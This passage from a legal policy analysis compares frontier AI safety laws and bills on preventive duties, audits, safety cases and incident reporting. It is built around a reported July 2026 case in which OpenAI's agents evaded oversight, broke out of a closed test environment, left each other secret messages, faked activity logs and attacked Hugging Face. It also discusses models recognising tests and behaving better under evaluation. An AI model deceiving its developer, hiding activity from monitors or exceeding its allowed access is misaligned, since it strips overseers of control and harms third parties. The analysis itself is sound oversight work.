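Some of these gaps would be smaller if the law selected companies and then regulated all their advanced AI work. Bogen mentions commentators who prefer this approach because it covers the big developers and spares start-ups. The EU's Digital Services Act offers a precedent, since it identifies the largest online platforms as those with at least 45 million monthly users. A covered company could not escape its duties by keeping a model internal or dividing the work among smaller models. The law would also apply more directly to failures inside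 a company, such as OpenAI's missed warnings before the July incident.

One objection to covering only large companies is that dangerous models do not come only from them. Bogen points out that a smaller organisation could build a model above the compute threshold, or a risky one below it. According to SB 53's findings, smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future, and California may then need more legislation. People who steal or download a model can also run it without the company that trained it. Large companies might try to split up to avoid the law, although the affiliate rules in SB 53 and the Kill Switch Act prevent the simplest version of this.

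The reply is right about small developers, but that is more a reason to add a rule for them than to abandon company-wide duties. At October transaction prices, 10^26 operations cost about $190 million, so few small organisations can train a model with that much computing from scratch. A legislature could cover every company that spends more than a set amount on AI computing each year, and apply the duties to all the advanced models it develops or runs. Spending is a better test than revenue because a laboratory with no customers still has to pay for chips. A separate rule could cover anyone else who releases or operates a model that passes a specified test of dangerous ability. The spending test would still need a rule for pricing chips that a company owns, but weekly changes in rental prices would rarely affect whether the law covers a company that spends billions.

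## What can developers be required to do before anything goes wrong?

The mildest preventive duty for developers is to publish a safety plan, and the strictest is to take precautions that the government has specified. The table lists seven laws and bills roughly in order of how much they require. An Illinois law of 2026 and SB 1047, a California bill that the state's governor vetoed in 2024, are new to this comparison. Some of these texts also require incident reports or a shutdown capability, which raise separate drafting problems.

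| Text | Who must act | What they must do | Evidence of compliance | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California law) | Large frontier developers | Write, implement, comply with and publish a safety framework | The framework, reports on released models, summaries of internal risk | Up to $1 million per violation |
| S. 2938 (pending US bill) | Developers of systems trained with over 10^26 operations | Participate in federal testing and supply materials | Participation; materials supplied on request | At least $1 million a day |
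| SB 315 (Illinois law) | Large frontier developers | Retain an independent auditor every year | The auditor's report | Fines, with a separate figure for repeat violations |
| AI Act, Article 55 (EU law) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Evaluate models; assess and mitigate systemic risks | Documented tests; adherence to the code of practice or an adequate alternative | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
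| SB 1047 (California bill, vetoed) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Safety protocol, test records, annual audit | Up to 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% |
| FRONTIER Act (pending US bill) | Very large frontier developers | Retain a licensed verifier and respond to its findings | The verifier's reports and opinions | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
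| UK superintelligence bill, section 13 (campaign draft) | Anyone developing AI systems | Take prescribed precautions | Whatever the regulations require | A fine that regulations would set |

### Publishing a safety plan

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The bill lists ten topics for the framework, including the thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities, the security of unreleased model weights, and the review before a decision to release a model or use it extensively inside the company.

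The most important words are "comply with", because they turn a company's promises into legal duties. If a company promises in its framework that a second team will review every test for dangerous capabilities, and then skips a review, it has broken the law even if the model is harmless. But the framework only has to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, and the law sets no minimum standard. A developer could therefore comply by honestly describing a plan that allows a high risk and then following it. Its lawyers also have a reason to prefer "we will conduct appropriate testing" to "we will test every model for 200 hours", because the company can be fined much more easily for breaking the second promise.

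A developer can also weaken its plan. It has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification, so it could apparently drop a promised test it found inconvenient and release the model weeks before explaining why.

The state relies heavily on what the company writes. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A company may redact trade secrets and security details from its published documents, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the redacted text for five years. The law also protects certain employees who disclose a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the public. These employees may be the only people able to tell the state that a company is ignoring its framework. For a company just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum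 penalty for a violation equals about 0.2% of annual revenue, which could easily be less than the cost of delaying a model by a week.

### Taking part in tests

S. 2938 would have federal officials do the testing. The U.S. Senate text would require a developer, on request, to give the Department of Energy the system's code, training data, weights and design details. The department's tests would include attacks by red teams, groups of experts who try to defeat a system's safeguards as a skilled adversary would. Each developer would then receive a formal report on the risks found in testing.

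The bill bans deployment by a developer that does not participate in testing, but it does not require the model to pass the tests. A company could learn that its model tried to disable its monitoring in half the tests and still legally release it the next day. The department could recommend containment measures but not impose them. The ban also applies only to access outside the developer's custody, so it would not stop a company from using an untested model internally.

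This choice is defensible for a temporary programme, since nobody yet knows what score should count as a pass. The department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress, possibly including licences, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The greater worry is that officials could ask for copies of every frontier model's weights, which would make the department an attractive target for thieves. Congress could reduce this risk by having officials test models on the developer's premises wherever possible.

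### Outside audit

Illinois became the third American state with a frontier AI law on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). The law goes further than those in California and New York by requiring developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty starts a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

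Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audits as a shift away from relying solely on developers' own documents. But an audit of compliance with a company's own plan can be no more demanding than the plan. If the plan requires staff to review security alerts every week, an auditor can check whether they did, but not whether weekly reviews are frequent enough. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached Modal and Hugging Face on consecutive days, so a company could have completed and documented every weekly review and still responded too late.

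US Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a pending House bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, contains a similar audit duty and includes rules to protect the auditor's independence. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have access to staff, systems and unredacted documents, although the developer may forbid copying or note-taking. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

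The bill is inconsistent about whether the government would see redacted material. One provision gives officials only a redacted copy of the audit report, while another requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the Under Secretary of Commerce an unredacted copy. The second provision is better because the first would let a company hide the auditor's most serious criticism from the officials responsible for acting on it.

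### Assessing and mitigating risk

Article 55 of the EU AI Act directly requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to reduce that risk. A provider is, roughly, a developer that puts a model on the EU market under its own name. Providers must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, and must "assess and mitigate" systemic risks. The European Commission has had the power to fine them since August 2026. A company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, far more than California's $1 million.

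The article does not specify how much mitigation is enough, a gap that the Commission's voluntary code of practice partly fills. The code names loss of control as one of four systemic risks that every signatory must assess. Signatories set criteria in advance, including a safety margin, for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. They should proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it meets those criteria. They send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies their decision and describes the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

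This is a stronger duty than publishing a plan, because the company commits to stopping. However, the company writes its own criteria, and the AI Office has to be able to tell when they are too lax. A company that refuses to sign the code is still bound by Article 55 and has to demonstrate compliance in another adequate way.

### Reasonable care

SB 1047 would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent their models from causing or materially enabling critical harms, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. An earlier version required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose a risk of such harms, which sounds closer to a guarantee. Legislators replaced that phrase in August 2024, shortly before they passed the bill.

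Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence law, and it adapts as knowledge improves. A safeguard that nobody had invented in 2024 might be an obvious precaution by 2027, and the legislature would not need to amend the law to require it. SB 1047 also listed factors for courts to consider, including the quality of a developer's safety protocol, whether the developer followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models.

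A court can compare a developer's precautions with those of other companies, but if all of them take the same weak precautions, it has no better example to use. It would probably hear expert witnesses disagree about what a prudent developer should have done to contain a system unlike any before it. Companies also dislike the standard because they cannot be certain in advance that they meet it, and because judges may find a risk more obvious after an accident than it was before. Car makers and hospitals have the same complaint, but they can learn from a long history of accidents and court decisions.

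Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it selected models by their cost and size rather than by whether people used them in high-risk settings. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which has no general duty of care. Due care appears only in the law's findings, according to which collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers "taking due care". Courts may use findings to interpret a law, but nobody can be fined for breaching them.

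### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The US FRONTIER Act has a different general standard. It defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Catastrophic risk has almost the same meaning as in SB 53, so it includes some risks from models that evade their developer's control.

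Reasonable care is about individual precautions. Under a well-known American formula, a person is negligent for omitting a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. The FRONTIER standard compares a model's total expected benefits with its total expected catastrophic losses. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $200 billion and expected catastrophic losses of $10 billion, and a $5 million monitoring system would halve those losses. Reasonable care would almost certainly require the monitoring system, but the model would meet the FRONTIER standard without it.

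Comparing totals also gives unstable results for the worst outcomes. If each life is worth $10 million, the deaths of all 8 billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million chance of that has an expected cost of $80 billion, so the same model would pass. At one in 100,000, the expected cost is $800 billion, and the model would fail badly. Nobody can estimate the chance of human extinction to within a factor of ten, so two honest assessors could easily reach opposite conclusions. They could also disagree about the benefits, since the bill does not specify whether to count the developer's profits or a military advantage over China.

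No clause plainly orders a developer to meet the standard either, but a very large frontier developer must hire an independent verification organisation with a federal licence. "Very large" means revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development in the past 36 months. At least every six months, the verifier assesses whether the developer's framework and practices achieve acceptable mitigation, and recommends corrections. The developer then has 14 days to describe the steps it has taken or intends to take, and the verifier has another seven days to give its opinion on whether they are adequate.

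If the opinion is that they are not, the bill has no express penalty for leaving the problem unfixed. The fines are for failing to hire a verifier, give it access or file the required documents. The bill mentions "corrective action obligations" and requires the Under Secretary to make rules on when corrective action is mandatory, so regulations might create a duty to fix the problem. But those rules come under the heading of licensing verifiers, and a company would certainly argue that they don't apply to it. The government has clear power to restrict a model only when the catastrophic risk is imminent.

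Fathom (2026), a non-profit that has championed independent verification, claims that the bill holds both AI companies and verifiers accountable to a single public standard. This is truer of the verifiers, which can lose their licences if the models they approve fall short of the standard, unless they identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. One of Fathom's own priorities is to give the government more ways to make companies close gaps early. Congress could do this by requiring a developer to carry out the verifier's corrections by a fixed date unless the Under Secretary approves an alternative. This duty would be easier to enforce than an order to make benefits outweigh risks.

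To get a licence, an applicant must have a plan that is adequate "to ensure" that the models it assesses achieve acceptable mitigation. Perhaps no applicant can show this for the most advanced systems. The assessment duty starts no earlier than a year after the government licenses the first verifier that has capacity to take on work, so if no applicant qualifies, the duty never starts. An official who wants the system to operate might therefore have to pretend that verifiers know more than they do.

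Like SB 53, the bill also leaves a gap for well-funded companies with little revenue. A frontier developer with revenue of $50 million or less over 36 months would not need a framework, auditor or verifier, however much it spent on AI.

This text may change soon. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill and might proceed without Obernolte. The new version would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, and would override only state laws that are less strict. The July text would prevent states from imposing their own substantive duties on developers on matters such as transparency and auditing, so it could have displaced the Illinois audits before they began.

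### Precautions fixed by regulation

Section 13 of ControlAI's draft leaves developers the least discretion. The Home Secretary would have to prescribe precautions against material improvements in precursor skills such as hacking. At a minimum, developers would have to filter their training data to reduce material likely to build these skills, and ensure that training does not reward behaviour that contributes to them. Failing to comply without a reasonable excuse would be an offence.

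If a minister prescribed specific precautions, such as filtering hacking manuals out of the training data, a company would know what to do, and an inspector could check whether it had run the required filter. But the safety of the model would depend on whether the minister had chosen the right precautions. Removing hacking manuals may achieve little, because hacking is closely related to ordinary programming. A company that knows a better method would still have to spend money on the prescribed one.

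The draft requires a "precautionary assessment" before any regulations are made, which is meant to hold the minister accountable. The assessment must describe the threats, explain how each precaution reduces them, and give evidence that the precautions are together adequate and no more restrictive than necessary. The minister would have to review it at least every six months. Few of the other texts include a duty to give reasons, and legislators could usefully copy it even if they reject the rest of the bill.

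The penalty clause cites the wrong subsection. Section 20 provides for a fine for an offence under section 13(7), but that subsection tells the minister when to review the assessment, and the offence is in section 13(9). Judges can correct obvious slips, but they are reluctant to do so when the correction would expose someone to punishment. The clause also omits the size of the fine, so no fine could be imposed until the minister set an amount and a percentage of turnover.

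### Following a process or achieving a result

Most of these duties require a company to follow a process. The company can usually tell whether it has complied, and an official can check its records before anyone gets hurt. But a company can publish its framework, pass its audit and file every report on time, and still lose control of a model, because none of these steps makes the model controllable. Staff may also start to care more about completing the documents than about the danger described in them.

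A duty to achieve a result avoids this. "A developer must not lose control of a frontier model" is short and hard to satisfy with paperwork. But nobody may know how to achieve that for a sufficiently capable system, in which case the duty acts as a ban for honest companies while reckless ones carry on. In theory, a company that has to pay for every accident still has a good reason to prevent them, even if perfect safety is impossible. This incentive weakens when the damage could exceed everything the company owns, and it disappears if nobody would survive to make the company pay.

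Legislators could get some of the benefits of both by requiring narrow results that engineers know how to achieve and test. For example, a law could require that no agent reach the internet from a test environment that is supposed to be closed. OpenAI's agents broke through that kind of barrier more than six weeks before they entered Hugging Face's systems. A breach of this duty would be easy to recognize and would come early enough to act on, though compliance would not prove that a model was safe. An agency would need to keep the list of required results up to date.

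### Models that recognise tests

Nearly every duty described here relies at some point on test results. That evidence would be weaker if models could tell when they were being tested, which Needham and colleagues examined in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and had models judge which were which. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, against 0.92 for a simple human baseline. Both models and people did better on transcripts of agents at work than on chats.

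This experiment shows that models can recognise many tests when asked, but not that they do so unprompted or then behave differently. Another 2025 study, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, provides evidence of both. Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's models to reason about rules against covert behaviour, such as secretly breaking instructions or withholding information. Across 26 evaluations, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from recognising the tests.

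According to Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the outside evaluator Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment because the model showed so much explicit awareness of being tested. Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Its decision is not evidence that the model was dangerous, but if a law had required a satisfactory test report, Anthropic would have been left without one or encouraged to find a less scrupulous evaluator.

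Passing a safety test can be much weaker evidence that a model is safe if dangerous models recognise the test and behave well. Suppose that one model in ten would disable its monitoring in real use, that a test catches 80% of such models, and that no safe model fails. A pass then lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 2%. If most of the dangerous models recognise the test and it catches only 20% of them, a pass lowers the chance only to about 8%. A failure is strong evidence of danger in both cases. A statute should therefore let a bad result trigger restrictions on its own, but should not treat a good result as proof that a company has complied.

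Under ControlAI's draft, test scores are not conclusive evidence, and that rule would suit this purpose. The draft also lets inspectors run tests that the company cannot observe and bar the company from keeping the detailed results. S. 2938 provides for classified tests and, where feasible, blind ones. Secrecy stops a developer from training a model on the exact questions, but it does not make an artificial situation more realistic.

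A law could also require developers to measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and to treat the test results as inconclusive if the rate is high. If this measurement relies on what the model writes in its reasoning, a developer could improve its figures by training the model not to mention being tested. The model might still recognise as many tests, and evaluators would have lost their best means of finding out.

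### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain required them for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people. The operator has to make the argument and the regulator has to accept it before operations begin. A similar requirement for AI would put the burden of proof on the developer, whereas a law that only lets officials object leaves that burden with the officials.

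*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four kinds of argument a developer could make: that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it if it tried, that it would behave well even though it could cause harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it to be safe. A model's ability to recognise tests weakens some of these arguments more than others. The argument from good behaviour is badly weakened if the model behaves well only when it suspects a test, and the argument from inability is weakened if the model might be hiding what it can do. The argument from control measures is less affected, because a red team can deliberately make a model act as an adversary and see whether the measures stop it, but the red team has to be at least as inventive as the real model would be.

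None of the American texts expressly requires a developer to submit a complete safety case for approval. The European code comes closest, with its report justifying why the risks are acceptable, but a developer may release the model before the AI Office approves the report. An unreleased model can also do harm, as one did in July 2026, so a statute could go further and prohibit extensive internal use of a frontier model until a regulator had accepted the safety case for that use.

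The objection that safety cases would become a paperwork exercise has a strong precedent. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. The official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had largely assumed the aircraft was safe and had treated the work as box-ticking. An AI developer would be tempted to do the same, with more money at stake and less experience to correct its assumptions.

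Legislators could reduce this danger by requiring the developer to include the strongest evidence against its own conclusion and to name in advance the events that would invalidate the case. If one of those events occurred, such as an agent reaching the internet from a closed environment, the developer would lose permission to use the model until it explained what had happened and the regulator accepted a revised case. The regulator would need staff who could find the flaws in an argument written by highly paid engineers. Without such staff, it would have to either approve any case that looked thorough or refuse them all.

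## Which incidents must be reported, and how soon?

When precautions fail, a government usually depends on the developer to explain what happened. A reporting law therefore has to define which incidents a developer must report to an authority and set a deadline for reporting them. California's SB 53 does both, but state officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, even though OpenAI's agents had evaded its oversight and carried out the attack.

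### How long a developer has

| Text | Status | Deadline | When the time starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California law, in force | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
| RAISE Act, as amended | New York law, effective 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one did |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary code | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement |
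| AI Kill Switch Act | Pending US bill | 15 days | The company becomes aware of the incident |

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to report incidents within 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Its successor, SB 53, allows 15 days. Governor Kathy Hochul wanted New York to adopt the 15-day deadline too, but legislators insisted on 72 hours, as Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported.

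The New York legislators also won a change to when the reporting period starts, which may matter more than its length. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72 hours can start when a developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, whereas under SB 53 the period starts only on discovery. A Californian company that strongly suspects an incident but has no proof could argue that it has not discovered one yet, and establishing whether a model deceived anyone might take months. New York's Department of Financial Services could clarify the test, since it has broad power to make rules under the Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

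The European Commission's code also covers suspected incidents. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that a signatory has two days to report that its model disrupted critical infrastructure, or that it reasonably suspects this. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days, according to the law firm BCLP. Article 55 of the AI Act requires even companies that have not signed the code to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

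Both state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, and the developer must then tell a suitable authority, such as the police. But the event must already be a critical safety incident, and most categories of incident require someone to have been harmed. If a model took over a hospital's drug pumps without deceiving its developer, the developer would apparently have no duty to report it until the model hurt somebody.

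The Kill Switch Act sets a 15-day reporting deadline, with no shorter one for emergencies. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order an immediate shutdown, but a company could lawfully wait the full 15 days before telling the Secretary about the incident.

Even a very short reporting deadline won't stop a fast attack. The agents that entered Hugging Face carried out more than 17,000 actions within hours, according to KQED. But an early report lets officials warn other possible victims. Arnold and Llerena (2026) suggest in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that a company should send a simple notice first and a thorough report later if quick reporting would interfere with containing the incident. SB 53 allows, but does not require, a developer to amend its first report when it learns more.

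### Harm, defeated control and deception

California's SB 53 lists four categories of critical safety incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Three require harm: theft of or tampering with model weights that results in death or injury, loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer. Arnold and Llerena point out that New York and Illinois use the same four categories.

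Harm is the easiest reporting trigger to prove but the least informative, because a government would learn of 50 deaths without a special report. It may still need one to learn that an AI system was responsible.

The Kill Switch Act and the European code also cover some cases in which a system defeats human control without hurting anyone. The American bill would require a company to report interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, or any loss-of-control scenario. The European code covers a model that copies its own weights out of secure storage. SB 1047 would have covered autonomous behaviour that no user had requested and that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that he believed the bill would have covered the July incident. He is probably right, though OpenAI could have argued that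 the incident did not demonstrably increase that risk.

Deception of the developer is the only reporting trigger in the state laws that does not require harm. This is sensible, because a company whose own monitoring gives it false information may not know what else has gone wrong. But the trigger does not cover a model that defeats its controls openly. If an agent switched off its monitoring and left an accurate record of doing so, SB 53 would not require a report unless someone was hurt.

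### The testing exclusion

Drafters add a testing exclusion, which keeps bad behaviour that developers deliberately provoke in tests from counting as an incident. Without it, a company whose red team spends weeks trying to make a model lie to its supervisors might have to report each success. Officials would receive thousands of reports about behaviour that harmed nobody, and the company would have a reason to test less.

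The exclusion in SB 53 applies only to the deception category, and only in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". A company that tests whether its model will falsify records does not have to report it when the model does so, but the exclusion does not cover a model that falsifies records during a mathematics test. It also does not cover deaths or injuries, even in a test of deception.

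Lieu's draft for the U.S. Congress has a much broader exclusion. All four kinds of incident in the bill are covered only if they occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Under a literal reading, if a model unexpectedly killed 12 people during a test, that would not be a reportable incident.

The draft defines red-teaming as structured testing that takes place in a controlled environment, simulates real-world conditions and uses adversarial methods to find flaws. It does not define "other structured testing". Courts often interpret a general phrase by looking at the specific example beside it, so a judge might decide that other structured testing must also take place in a controlled environment. But a company could argue that "other" structured testing must lack at least one of red-teaming's three features, and that the missing feature could be the controlled environment.

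Under the second reading, a company might claim that structured testing includes a trial at a working power station, or a limited release to 10,000 customers whose results it measures. Structured testing might even include reinforcement learning, because a program scores the model's attempts at each task. The drafters could prevent this by ending the exclusion when a system affects anything outside the test environment, or when the people in charge can no longer stop the test. They should also state that the exclusion never covers harm to outsiders.

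### Did OpenAI have to report?

SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified OpenAI in January 2026 as the only publicly known large frontier developer, so the company was almost certainly subject to the law. The Kill Switch Act is only a bill, so the results of applying it here are hypothetical. They also assume that the bill covers OpenAI's internal models, which is uncertain.

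| Clause | Did the incident meet it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: access to weights that causes death or injury | No | Nobody is known to have been hurt |
| SB 53: harm from a catastrophic risk | No | The known harm was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| SB 53: loss of control that causes death or injury | No | Nobody is known to have been hurt |
| SB 53: deception that shows increased catastrophic risk | Arguable | The agents hid their activity, but the increase in risk is disputed |
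| Kill Switch Act: interference with a shutdown instruction | Probably not | OpenAI ended the runs once it tried |
| Kill Switch Act: ten deaths or $100 million in damage | Probably not | There were no known deaths, and the known losses were limited |
| Kill Switch Act: concealment from monitoring | Yes, unless the testing exclusion applies | Agents faked parts of their activity logs |
| Kill Switch Act: loss of control | Probably, unless the testing exclusion applies | Agents got around limits on internet access without permission |

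Under SB 53, whether the incident must be reported depends on the deception category. Arnold and Llerena examined that category in July and found every element uncertain. They could not tell whether the agents had hidden anything from OpenAI or had just used every available means to solve the task. There is much less doubt now that the agents hid something, because METR reported in late August that they had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their logs, according to Mission Local.

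The testing exclusion in SB 53 probably does not help OpenAI, because OpenAI designed the evaluation to elicit hacking, and this category concerns deception of the developer. OpenAI could argue that hacking includes evading security controls, so the evaluation was designed to elicit some of this behaviour too. But OpenAI did not ask the agents to falsify its records.

The hardest element to prove is that the incident "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena considered an intrusion with limited financial harm and no injuries too remote from a disaster that kills dozens of people or destroys $1 billion of property. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk mentions cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the agents did both. The provision also requires evidence of increased risk, not of catastrophic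 harm. About 700 agents joined an attack that their developer failed to notice for days, which makes it reasonable to infer that a much more damaging attack is more likely than people had thought. However, the law doesn't specify the baseline for measuring the increase in risk or how large the increase must be.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold". He spoke about two weeks before METR published its evidence of concealment, although his office may have had information that the public did not. His view does not bind the courts or Attorney General Rob Bonta, who has announced an investigation and is the only official who can sue for a penalty under the law. On the evidence now public, the argument for a duty to report is at least as strong as the argument against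 it.

### Was the environment still controlled?

OpenAI intended its evaluation environment to be closed, so if a court judged the environment by its design, the whole episode might count as red-teaming under the Kill Switch Act. It is better to judge the environment by what happened, because a controlled environment is meant to keep the consequences of a test inside it. On that reading, the environment stopped being controlled when agents reached the internet. The company could still argue that the episode was "other structured testing".

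The phrase "outside of" is also somewhat unclear here. The attack took place outside the test environment but during the test, and the agents were looking for answers to the test's questions. A company would emphasize the timing and the agents' purpose, while a regulator would emphasize that the servers belonged to Hugging Face.

The exclusion for testing may not cover what happened earlier. The agents first communicated and reached the internet without permission in May, when OpenAI was training models. Training is not ordinarily considered testing, even though it involves scored tasks. The Kill Switch Act might therefore have required OpenAI to report harmless misconduct during training but not the later attack on a real company. The drafters probably did not intend this.

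### When did OpenAI become aware?

The table shows the reporting deadline for each date on which OpenAI might have known enough to trigger it. It uses 31 May for the activity that a team noticed in late May, and its deadlines apply only if what staff knew on each date amounted to a reportable incident.

| Starting date | What staff knew | 15-day deadline (SB 53, Kill Switch Act) | 72-hour deadline (RAISE Act) |
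|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May | A team had seen some unauthorized activity | 15 June | 3 June |
| 5 July | Staff were handling a security incident | 20 July | 8 July |
| 19 July | A security alert led OpenAI to begin stopping the runs | 3 August | 22 July |
| 20 July | OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face | 4 August | 23 July |

The last date is the easiest to defend, because OpenAI knew by then that an attack had happened and that its own agents were responsible. It told the public on 21 July, well before any deadline counted from the last date. However, SB 53 requires a report to the Office of Emergency Services, so a public statement alone is not enough.

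The staff who handled the incident on 5 July did not grasp its significance. Under SB 53 or the Kill Switch Act, OpenAI could argue that it had therefore not discovered, or become aware of, a reportable incident. New York's test is stricter because it depends on whether the facts support a reasonable belief that such an incident occurred. It is arguable whether they did, but if so, the report would have been due on 8 July, one day before agents broke into Modal.

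None of the American texts specifies whose knowledge counts as the company's. If one researcher sees a suspicious message and never tells the security team, it is unclear whether the company is aware of it. A drafter could start the reporting period when any employee with safety or security duties learns the relevant facts. Without such a rule, a company with poor internal communication gets more time to report than a well-run one.

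Both texts would require OpenAI to report the incident. Hugging Face, as the victim, would have no duty to report, but SB 53 lets any member of the public do so. Hugging Face could therefore have filed a report on 16 July without knowing whose agents had attacked it. None of the American texts requires a developer whose model attacks a company to warn that company, though data breach laws might.

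OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wants developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. A duty to monitor would be valuable, because companies that must report only the incidents they know about have an incentive not to look for them. But OpenAI's wording fits the Hugging Face break-in too closely. It might not cover agents that took over their own developer's network, as OpenAI's did in July, or a model that rented a server and copied itself there.

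### Near misses and too many reports

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Near misses are useful to report because they usually outnumber disasters, and people can learn from them without anyone dying. Arnold and Llerena would at least require reports of model theft and loss of control, even when nobody is harmed. More generally, they would base reporting on whether an event is likely to change what the government or the public understands about risk, for example by revealing unexpected abilities or security failures.

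That principle is right but hard for a company to apply, because the company would have to guess what officials already understand. A list of events would work better, and an agency could revise it as incidents became familiar. The list might include an agent that reaches the internet from a closed environment, a failed stop command, or falsified logs.

Even a good list of reportable incidents could produce too many reports. If a company trains thousands of agents a day and one in 1,000 tries something forbidden, staff could face several reports a day about agents that ordinary safeguards had stopped. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes a scale of warning levels that could help sort these events. Level 1 covers signs of loss of control seen only in research or controlled evaluations, Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, and Level 4 includes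 strategic concealment and measurable harm. A law could require a quarterly summary of Level 1 events and a prompt report of anything more serious. It would also need a rule for events that begin in an evaluation and spread beyond it, as the July incident did.

More reports are useful only if someone competent reads them. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) treat the sorting of incident information as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk. The state's form gives staff little to sort, because a developer has to provide only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. To understand the July incident, officials would also need to know how strong the test environment was, what instructions the agents had, and how long the company took to detect them. The Kill Switch Act would let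 the Secretary subpoena documents and testimony, so a short first report need not limit what officials eventually learn.

### Confidential reports, and no published count

Developers are more likely to report candidly if competitors and hackers cannot read their reports. All three American texts exempt incident reports from public records laws. California may share a report with the legislature, the governor, federal officials or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security. The Kill Switch Act would require the Secretary to inform Congress only after issuing an order, so Congress might never hear about a serious incident that the company had contained on its own.

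From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual public summary that anonymizes and combines the incidents, and New York must do the same from a year later. Anonymity may be impossible because so few companies are subject to these laws. Most people in the industry would recognize the company from any description detailed enough to be useful.

California does not appear to have published how many reports it has received under SB 53. Cal OES's web page for the reporting portal, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, describes what developers and the public can submit but gives no count. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether "anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A count would help only a little, because zero reports could mean that no qualifying incidents had occurred, that the definition was too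 narrow, or that companies were ignoring the law. The state could distinguish these explanations more easily if developers had to file a signed statement every quarter, even when they had nothing to report.

### Protecting those who report

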